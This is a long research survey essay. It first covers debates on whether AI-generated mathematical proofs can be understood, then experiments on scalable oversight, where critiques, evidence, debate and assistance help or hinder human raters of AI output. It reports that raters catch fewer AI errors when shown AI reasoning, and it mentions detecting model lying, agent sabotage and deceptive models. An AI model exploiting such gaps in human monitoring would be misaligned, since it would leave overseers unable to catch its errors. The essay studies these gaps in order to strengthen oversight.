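DeMillo and Lipton go further than Gamburd in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a proof becomes part of mathematics through a social process, as people read it, criticise it and reuse its ideas. They now write that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". In their view, it conveys only whether it has been verified, and it is effectively useless if a graduate student cannot get a new idea from it. They also think OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts did harm, because mathematicians would have to spend their limited time looking for the few worthwhile results. They cite Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. If that happens often, machine proofs could leave people understanding less than they otherwise would.

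"Effectively zero" is too strong, though the concern about time and motivation is reasonable. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and DeMillo and Lipton point out that these theorems remain valid whether or not the hypothesis holds. Once someone proves the hypothesis, people can also rely on the theorems' conclusions. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to give the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. People can now rely on Miller's test unconditionally, whether or not they understand Alpöge's proof.

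A Lean proof also contains far more than one bit. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, discuss Yehuda Rav's 1999 thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while they search for proofs. The oracle's answer would be a single bit, whereas Sernau and Rubinstein could analyze Alpöge's code, and Holtz could build on what they found. This looks much like the social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe, except that it starts from a machine proof.

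Weatherall and Wolfson argue, more moderately, that a formally correct proof can have no value for mathematicians and that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. On their view, producing a correct proof is not in itself a contribution, but a certified proof could become valuable later, once people have worked on it.

Tao and his critics agree on a practical way to tell whether it has. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions from the audience. Tao proposes that authors publish a result only if they can show they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. A speaker could prepare with an AI's help, but unexpected questions would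 soon reveal whether she had only memorised its explanation. Buckmaster's phone call with Tao suggests that the Euler proof could meet this standard. The Riemann proof could not yet meet it in early December, unless someone had privately understood the estimate.

### Whether the methods come to seem natural

Someone who can explain each step of a proof may still not find its method natural. In August 2026 the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers reviewed what AI had achieved in mathematics. He found that its successes were mostly counterexamples, which the systems had found by drawing on wide knowledge and trying many approaches that people would have thought unlikely to work. Gamburd quotes the test Gowers proposed for a further advance, which is whether AI can prove theorems by new and surprising methods that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

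People can apply this test only after they have understood a proof, so it measures the readers' progress as well as the AI's. Of the three results, the unit distance construction has the strongest case for passing, given Alon's praise, but it is another counterexample. It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof passes. If Alpöge is right that most of it is unnecessary, mathematicians may find a natural version that looks quite different from Claude's original.

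Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, has proposed a test that gives the AI no existing mathematics to learn from, much as AlphaZero learned chess without human games. Researchers would ask it whether a deep conjecture is true. Gamburd reports that Sarnak expects the AI to fail, because the known proofs of most such theorems depend on theories that people built over generations. Sarnak thinks that if he is wrong, mathematicians could know that important statements are true without understanding why.

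Today's systems have learned from human mathematics, which makes their proofs easier to understand than they might have been. The theories behind the Riemann estimate all have textbooks and human experts. Readers have to master an unusual number of these theories at once, but they do not have to start from concepts that no person has used. Researchers who wanted to learn from AlphaZero had no such textbooks, so they had to extract its concepts from the network's internal activity.

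### Asking AI to rewrite its proofs

AI can rewrite a machine proof to make it easier to read, though DeMillo and Lipton write as if such a proof stays unreadable until people do the work of reading it. In October 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted a blogger who had found most or all of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts hard to read, even for experts. The blogger reported that someone called Lance had asked Claude for a better-written version of the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain computing problems, and that Claude had produced one. The blogger wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. This anecdote about a single paper shows that a rewrite takes little effort to get, but not that the rewrite was accurate or that readers learned more from it.

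Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes rewriting a proof by searching through equivalent versions for one that is short when written in terms of concepts people already know. Programmers similarly make a program easier to understand by replacing repeated passages with a single named routine. An AI that never introduces a useful definition may repeat the same argument hundreds of times.

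Sernau's work on the Riemann proof supports this, since it shows how much an AI-assisted rewrite can remove. But it also shows that length is an imperfect guide. The edition Sernau's team made for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need things that a proof checker does not.

Anyone can rerun the checks on a proof rewritten in Lean, so a mistake in the rewrite cannot go unnoticed. But in an English rewrite, an AI could make a passage clearer by leaving out a difficulty or giving a reason that sounds right but is wrong, and readers who cannot follow the original would have trouble noticing.

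Some evidence suggests that AI can write for experts when the problems are smaller. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians know but have never posted online, and experts referee the answers for correctness and exposition. According to Tao, at least one of four systems passed on seven of the ten problems in the second batch, which used models available in May 2026. A pass meant that the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. AI can also write for beginners. Claude Fable 5.2 produced *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive website that starts from a sum readers could do by hand and has one chapter on the proof.

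These examples show that AI can write explanations that look good, and referees accepted those in First Proof, but no one measured what readers learned in any of them. To measure this, researchers could give some graduate students an original AI-written paper and others an AI's rewrite of it, with equal time to study. Both groups would then explain the main idea without notes, look for an error planted in a copy of the proof, and try to prove a related result. Asking the students how clear the paper was would not be enough, because if Tao is right about text that is too smooth, those with the rewrite would rate it as clearer but do worse on the related result.

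## Whether AI critiques and evidence make people better judges

Raters who judge AI outputs for training usually have minutes, while mathematicians can spend months on a proof they want to understand. The raters need to reach the right verdict even if they don't understand the work in depth. AI can help them by pointing out flaws, collecting evidence or arguing both sides of a question. Since 2022, researchers have measured how much this help improves people's judgments. The results depend heavily on what the AI shows people and how good they already are at the task.

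### Early experiments with critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained an OpenAI language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In a typical example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

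Raters then read summaries and wrote down every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Some of them also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These raters listed about 50% more flaws than raters working alone and took only a little longer. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found a greater number of serious ones.

Raters who list more flaws with a model's help might be adopting critiques that are wrong. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write some summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and record what it was. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote these summaries also judged whether the raters' criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of criticisms from unaided raters and 71% from assisted raters, so the two groups' criticisms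 were about equally reliable. But assisted raters made more criticisms, and therefore more mistaken ones. The published figures imply roughly 0.4 mistaken criticisms per summary with assistance, compared with 0.2 without it.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. They needed programs with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also collected code in which a rater had already caught a bug that ChatGPT had made. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed code without help, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example.

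Contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the bugs, and in more than 80% when contractors had inserted them. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did.

Some reviewers received a CriticGPT critique as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques people wrote alone, but no more than CriticGPT's. The reviewers contributed mainly by removing false alarms, which left fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than in CriticGPT's critiques, though more than in critiques by unaided people.

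### What a caught flaw proves

A critique can lead a rater to a real flaw that she might otherwise have missed. Her final judgements may still be no more accurate overall, because she also has to recognise good work. The summaries with hidden flaws and the programs with inserted bugs all deserved criticism, so a critic that objected to everything would do well on those tests. A rater who trusted that critic would reject every good output too. This is a practical concern, because McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

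The same doubt applies to the ratings of summaries. Raters found fault with 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and 78% when given critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may have been more accurate, or the critiques may have made raters too harsh. Saunders and colleagues had no objective way to tell, and they acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary can look like a good critique of a bad one.

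McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of answers that had been called flawless. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help raters, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, while those in the second were not preselected. But it does show that a critic can direct people's limited time to answers worth rechecking.

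A judge can reject a flawed proof only because she misread a harmless step, and most experiments would still score her as correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has mostly recorded whether judges accept or reject a solution, and has rarely checked whether they found the real error. Their own test problems include arguments that correctly call a program faulty but name the wrong fault. If judges often succeed by such luck, their accuracy is weak evidence of how they will do on harder problems.

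Neither OpenAI study tested the final aim, which is to train better models. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, because a direct test was too expensive. But they also noted that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones that make training worse.

### Sending the AI's uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured final judgements against an answer key. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the key used the majority label.

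The researchers then built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects exact quotations as evidence, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that agree with that verdict. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 remaining runs, the confidence is about 0.61.

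The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters, online workers with no special training in fact-checking, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Five or six of them rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix to the paper). By either figure, replacing the AI with these raters would have made the labels less accurate.

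People did better than the AI where it was unsure, however, so Jain and colleagues combined the two with a simple rule:

- if the AI's confidence is above 0.62, use the AI's verdict;
- if it is 0.62 or lower, use the majority vote of human raters.

The rule sent 280 sentences to people, whose vote was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

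The rule has a more serious limit as a method of oversight. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and the published figures imply that about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked. Even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The AI's confidence also measures only whether its runs agree. If it makes the same mistake every time, its confidence is 1 and no person checks the sentence, so the rule is most likely to miss systematic errors, which do the most damage in training.

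### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tried to help people with the difficult sentences. This is an unusual test of AI assistance, because on these sentences the assistant was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. They compared ten conditions, with different raters in each:

- One group worked without the assistant.
- One saw only the AI's search queries and results.
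- One saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected from them.
- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, in some cases with the evidence.
- One saw a short debate, with one full AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

Only the group with search results and selected quotations did significantly better than the unaided group. The table below shows how individual raters did on the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is an estimate from the other published numbers.

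| What raters saw | Correct where the AI's verdict was right | Correct where it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Of the forms of assistance, the complete explanation helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. It lowered their error-catching rate from 61.5% to about 45%, which cancelled most of the benefit. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also significantly lowered the rate.

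Quotations helped without this drawback, probably because raters still had to draw their own conclusions. If the AI finds a relevant passage but misreads it, a rater who sees only the passage may still read it correctly, while one who also sees the AI's reasoning may accept the misreading. Selecting the quotations also mattered, since raters who saw the search results without selected quotations did no better than unaided raters, although they spent the longest on each sentence.

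Raters saw warnings in the instructions and on the screen that the AI could be wrong. In another version of the experiment, they could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

The case for evidence is promising but not conclusive. Its advantage had a *p*-value of 0.023, so if evidence had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with the baseline. Even if none of them had an effect, the chance of at least one *p*-value this low would be nearly one in five, treating the comparisons as independent.

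The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, to take a majority vote. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, these votes brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unaided votes from the first wave. This is one of the few demonstrations that people with AI help can improve on an AI that is better than they are overall. But the researchers had opened the follow-up to everyone who had taken part before, so the raters may have been more skilled as well as better informed.

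### When unaided raters got better

A later wave of the same study suggests that the raters' skill mattered a great deal. Jain and colleagues opened all the tasks to the whole pool of raters and again measured how well they did unaided. Individual raters now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% and slightly better than the earlier raters did with quotations.

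For these raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference. With the same routing rule, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided votes and 90.5% when raters saw quotations. Better raters alone therefore account for one of the two points that had seemed to come from evidence. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy even on average, with individual accuracy on the difficult sentences falling to 70.0%, four points below that of unaided raters.

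This is the expected result if raters improve while the assistant stays the same. Skilled raters can presumably find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotations help them less. They also risk a larger drop in accuracy if they follow the assistant's verdicts, which are wrong on two in five of these sentences.

The rise could be due to practice or selection, and the study's data cannot separate the two. Jain and colleagues attribute it to practice, and many raters had experience with this task or with fact-checking for other teams. But raters could choose whether to take part again. If those who were good at fact-checking, or enjoyed it, came back more often, the average would rise even if nobody had improved. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to later ones, using new sentences of similar difficulty.

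The majority votes add to the uncertainty. They rose to 85.8%, five points above the main text's figure for the first wave but only one point above the appendix's. If the appendix is right, the first crowd collectively knew nearly as much as the later one, and individuals mostly became more consistent. This comparison is rough, because the later votes combined fewer ratings per sentence.

If practice explains the rise, these raters are a counterexample to the strong form of the fixed-evaluator assumption, since ordinary people got better at judging AI output within a single research project. If selection explains it, the study shows only that a developer can find better evaluators, which improves oversight until the developer has hired the best people available. Either way, the study doesn't test the weak form, because the AI fact-checker was the same throughout. The fact-checker was still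 more accurate overall than the improved raters, and developers have since released much stronger models than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Showing both sides in a debate

When an AI assistant gives a single verdict, the rater has to work out for herself what it overlooked. In a debate, a second AI has a reason to tell her. If one debater quotes a passage misleadingly, its opponent can quote the next line, which changes the meaning. An AI trained to win such debates should learn to avoid claims that an opponent can easily expose. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes as the key condition for debate.

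"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" tested whether debate helps people judge answers from experts who know more than they do. Human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, stood in for future AI. They had read a science-fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and short exact quotations. Other judges instead questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer only half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% with a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

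Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debates and with a single adviser. In 46% of the wrong decisions after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of those with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters would make such omissions less often, whereas more skilled advisers would obscure evidence more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, however, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two methods.

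Stronger AI debaters have helped people judge more accurately. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the most persuasive was used. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. People who can read the whole story score about 89% on such questions. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for oversight, because future systems will probably argue better.

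In both studies, though, the judges' main disadvantage was that they had not read the story. They could have answered most of the questions after an hour's reading. The results show that debate can pass information from people or machines to a judge who lacks it, but not that it helps her with an argument she could not follow even with all the facts. In the Google DeepMind study, where raters could search the web, those who saw a debate scored 64.9% on the difficult sentences, slightly but not significantly below unaided raters. This was a weak version of debate, with one turn per side and twice as much text as any other condition, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it.

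Newer experiments don't hide a text from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a single adviser argued for one side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. After the debate, the share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate,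 the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful.

Judges who read a debate improved, but finished only moderately above chance (50%). There were 92 people with debates and 80 with a single adviser, too few to establish that the debate group finished more accurate. The best result came from combining several people's judgements and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before deciding did not improve accuracy.

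Carro and colleagues also tried weaker AI models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer about 85% of the time before reading any debate and 79% afterwards, but the drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. The debates helped people more reliably than they helped AI judges, but people would have been right far more often if they had asked one of these weaker models and accepted its answer.

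### Teams compared with their better member

This pattern is also common outside research on oversight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, it expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group.

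Teams did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64, so AI assistance usually raised aided ability above unaided ability. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23. The result depended strongly on which one that was:

| Better performer alone | Team compared with that performer (*g*) |
|---|---|
| The person | +0.46 |
| The AI | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. When identifying birds in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, but together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. People who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong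 times, as human partners of strong chess engines do.

This helps explain why the routing rule worked for fact-checking. The AI was the better judge across all the sentences taken together, and people would have changed many of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. The rule gave people only the sentences on which they were the better judges, which moved them from the second row of the table to the first. As AI improves, such sentences become rarer and harder to identify.

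The average loss is not a reason to leave evaluation to AI, because a developer cannot test an AI by accepting its verdicts. Most of the tasks were also less open-ended than judging a long AI answer. Teams slightly outperformed their better member on tasks that involved creating something rather than choosing between options, but that gain was not statistically significant.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with such feedback. Most of these experiments were therefore designed with a version of the fixed-evaluator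 assumption built in.

Feedback was associated with better results, especially when the AI explained its answers. Teams did worse than their better member by 0.31 when people saw explanations but got no feedback. With both, teams did better than that member by 0.30, though this estimate rests on only 24 measurements and its range of uncertainty includes zero. Perhaps people need to see which of the AI's arguments turn out to be wrong before they can tell good ones from bad. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so Berger and colleagues describe their result as a correlation.

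Feedback may partly teach people to agree with the AI. In three studies with detailed enough data, participants who had useful signals about the AI's accuracy gradually moved towards its answers when it performed better than they did. This shift doesn't necessarily increase the share of errors they catch.

Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. Developers could train raters on programs with planted bugs or on sentences that experts have already checked, and tell them after each judgement whether they were right. This would help with work that no expert can check only if the AI's mistakes there resembled the ones raters had practised on.

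## When people helped by AI miss its errors

In Jain and colleagues' study, fact-checkers caught fewer of the AI's errors when they could see its reasoning and verdict, and most of this loss didn't show in their overall accuracy. The study covered one task and one AI, but a larger study has since found the same pattern across several kinds of safety work. Other researchers have found related effects in people who questioned an AI for a few minutes, checked its answers for hours, or worked with it on a data analysis.

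### Eight kinds of oversight task

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets that resemble the work of checking AI systems. Raters answered factual questions, decided whether a model was lying, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions, or judged whether an agent's plan was safe. The researchers kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, because an AI that makes few mistakes leaves people little to correct. At least three raters judged each item without help, and at least three judged it with each kind of help. The most common answer counted as the group's.

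Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In Top-N assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet listed up to three likely answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose the final answer. The interface shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage raters from simply taking its most confident answer. In iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, it filled in an answer for the rater to accept or edit. The rater answered the rest, and Gemini combined the results into a final answer for the rater to review.

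The table compares each kind of help with no help. The figures for items the AI got right were calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Top-N help from Sonnet | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
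| Subtask help from Gemini | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Top-N help left overall accuracy almost unchanged because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People did better on the items Sonnet got right, which added about 4.8 points, and worse on the items it got wrong, which took away about 5.6. With Gemini's subtasks, the gain was 7.3 points and the loss 5.3, so overall accuracy rose slightly. In both cases, the error-catching rate fell by about two fifths, which can't be seen from overall accuracy alone.

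This loss limits what a developer can achieve by combining people with the AI. Suppose someone could always tell whether to use the people's answer or the AI's whenever one of them was right. The combined accuracy would then be

best possible accuracy = *p* + Ω

where *p* is again the AI's own accuracy and Ω is the share of all items that people get right and the AI gets wrong. For Sonnet and unaided people, this comes to 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. With Top-N help, Ω shrinks to about 7.1% and the best possible accuracy to about 72%.

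Real methods of choosing between the two answers fell far short of these ceilings. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Jain and colleagues' simple fact-checking rule, which sent the AI's uncertain cases to people, therefore doesn't seem to carry over to other tasks without more work.

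The fall in error-catching is most worrying when raters judge whether plans are safe. The SafeAgentBench dataset contains safe and dangerous plans for AI agents that control robots. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 84.9% with subtask help, and 81.2% with Top-N help. The share they misjudged therefore rose from about one in ten without help to nearly one in five with Top-N help. Raters with help did better on the safe plans, but approving a dangerous plan is usually worse than blocking a harmless one.

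### Correct answers that raters passed over

Top-N was meant to prevent over-reliance by showing people alternatives. It worked badly when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right. In these cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on questions about whether a model was lying, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred. With at most three candidates, picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time.

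Raters could not see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they were not deferring to its ranking. They must have found either the wrong answer itself or Sonnet's reasons for it more convincing. Some of this is expected, because an answer that misleads a model trained on human writing will often mislead people too. But a list of options evidently does not help much when the same model writes the arguments for all of them.

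Subtask delegation had a different problem. It was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. The raters mostly reviewed Gemini's work instead of contributing their own.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, which were based on legislation and medical sources. Top-N lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions that people can look up, but this loss is weak evidence about AI help in general. The assistants had no web search, while unaided raters may have been searching for themselves, and an assistant with search might have done much better.

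### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not establish that AI help caused the changes. They collected the conditions in separate online studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so people in one study may have been more careful than those in another. This risk is greatest where there were few raters. Only 11 people rated the robot plans without help, averaging about 175 judgements each, and three or four unusually alert people among them could explain much of the difference on unsafe plans.

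The researchers also describe two mistakes they found and corrected. Early in the project, the unaided group on one dataset had about seven ratings per question and the aided groups about three. A vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so help falsely appeared harmful. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, and this accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtask help. Either error could change the result, so small differences in overall accuracy between such groups have to be read carefully.

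Error-catching fell by 14 to 16 points, much more than those differences, and it fell with both models and both kinds of help. This matches what Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters an AI's verdict. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, partly because Shi and colleagues compared raters with the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave when working alone, which were not always the answers that raters saw.

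### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned participants in two experiments. The AI was right on exactly three quarters of the questions, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". This setup is closer to real use than the debate experiments in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. They first answered alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The instructions described methods that had seemed to work in earlier research, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each option in a separate conversation. Half of the participants also read two AI-written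 arguments, one for each option, before the conversation.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answer it gave when asked directly, without judging it themselves.

Each person saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (37.5%). Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer, so the participant only had to agree. Another 12 were misclicks, lucky guesses and similar cases. In the remaining 40, about one in five of all the errors, people worked something out by questioning the model, usually by getting it to contradict itself.

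Those 40 cases are real successes, but the method depends on the AI being inconsistent. Newer models contradict themselves less, and a model trying to deceive would avoid contradicting itself. One participant's style of questioning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on similar questions from 75% to nearly 85% when the researchers had the model imitate the conversation. The long exchanges had mainly given the model more chances to reconsider its answer, so the improvement came from the model's own ability. Today's models already reconsider their answers this way before they reply.

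Reading arguments for both options did not significantly raise people's overall accuracy. But people who read them moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong. They scored 73%, level with the model, whereas people who had only the conversation scored 69%, significantly below it. This agrees with the better results from debate. The researchers had not planned the analysis of error-catching in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

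### Sixteen hours of research

The participants in that experiment had a median of seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. The second experiment removed both limits. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, picked for good work on a trial task, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, which adds up to roughly 16 hours of checking per person.

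Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that differed between the options. Experts confirmed that where GPT-4 was wrong, each list contained at least one suggestion likely to lead a layperson toward the correct answer.

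The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. In the first of two waves of recruits, the people with lists did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers improved the instructions and began paying a bonus for correct answers.

Researching the questions made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has just read a fluent argument for option A will tend to search for option A. However, people might also become more confident simply because they have spent 20 minutes on research. Separating these explanations would require a large group that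 researched the questions before seeing any AI answer, but only ten people in the study worked without AI.

On these questions, committed people with 20 minutes and internet access still did no better than they would have by accepting the AI's answers. Lack of time is therefore a less convincing explanation for poor oversight, including for most of the errors that Wen and colleagues' hurried raters missed.

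### An earlier success, reconsidered

*Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result in scalable oversight. People who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model did better than either the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that skilful questioning partly explained the improvement, and the methods that Recchia and colleagues taught their own participants came from this work.

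Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found little sign that questioning the model had helped on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge that was one of the two question sets. People who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right than people who sent one or none. The same thing happened in a replication. They propose that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

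With this rule, a person and a model can score higher together than either would alone. Suppose that the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and that the model is right 70% of the time, both on those 30 and on the rest. She answers the 30 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right. Together they score 79, compared with 70 for the model alone. But she catches none of the model's 21 errors on the questions she couldn't answer. If a later model knows everything she knows, the pair will score no higher than the model alone.

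The reanalysis has limits. People presumably ask more follow-up questions when a problem is hard, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the length helps. The rule also cannot explain the gains on the other set of questions, which tested comprehension of long texts. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that people may have contributed different skills there. But the rule offers a plausible reason why the success did not repeat when the researchers chose questions on which laypeople knew almost nothing.

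### Analysts and the agent's coin flip

These questions all had right answers, but much professional work consists of choosing between reasonable options. AI companies often assume that people will keep making such choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual expectation that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and what the results mean. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this expectation in a randomised trial.

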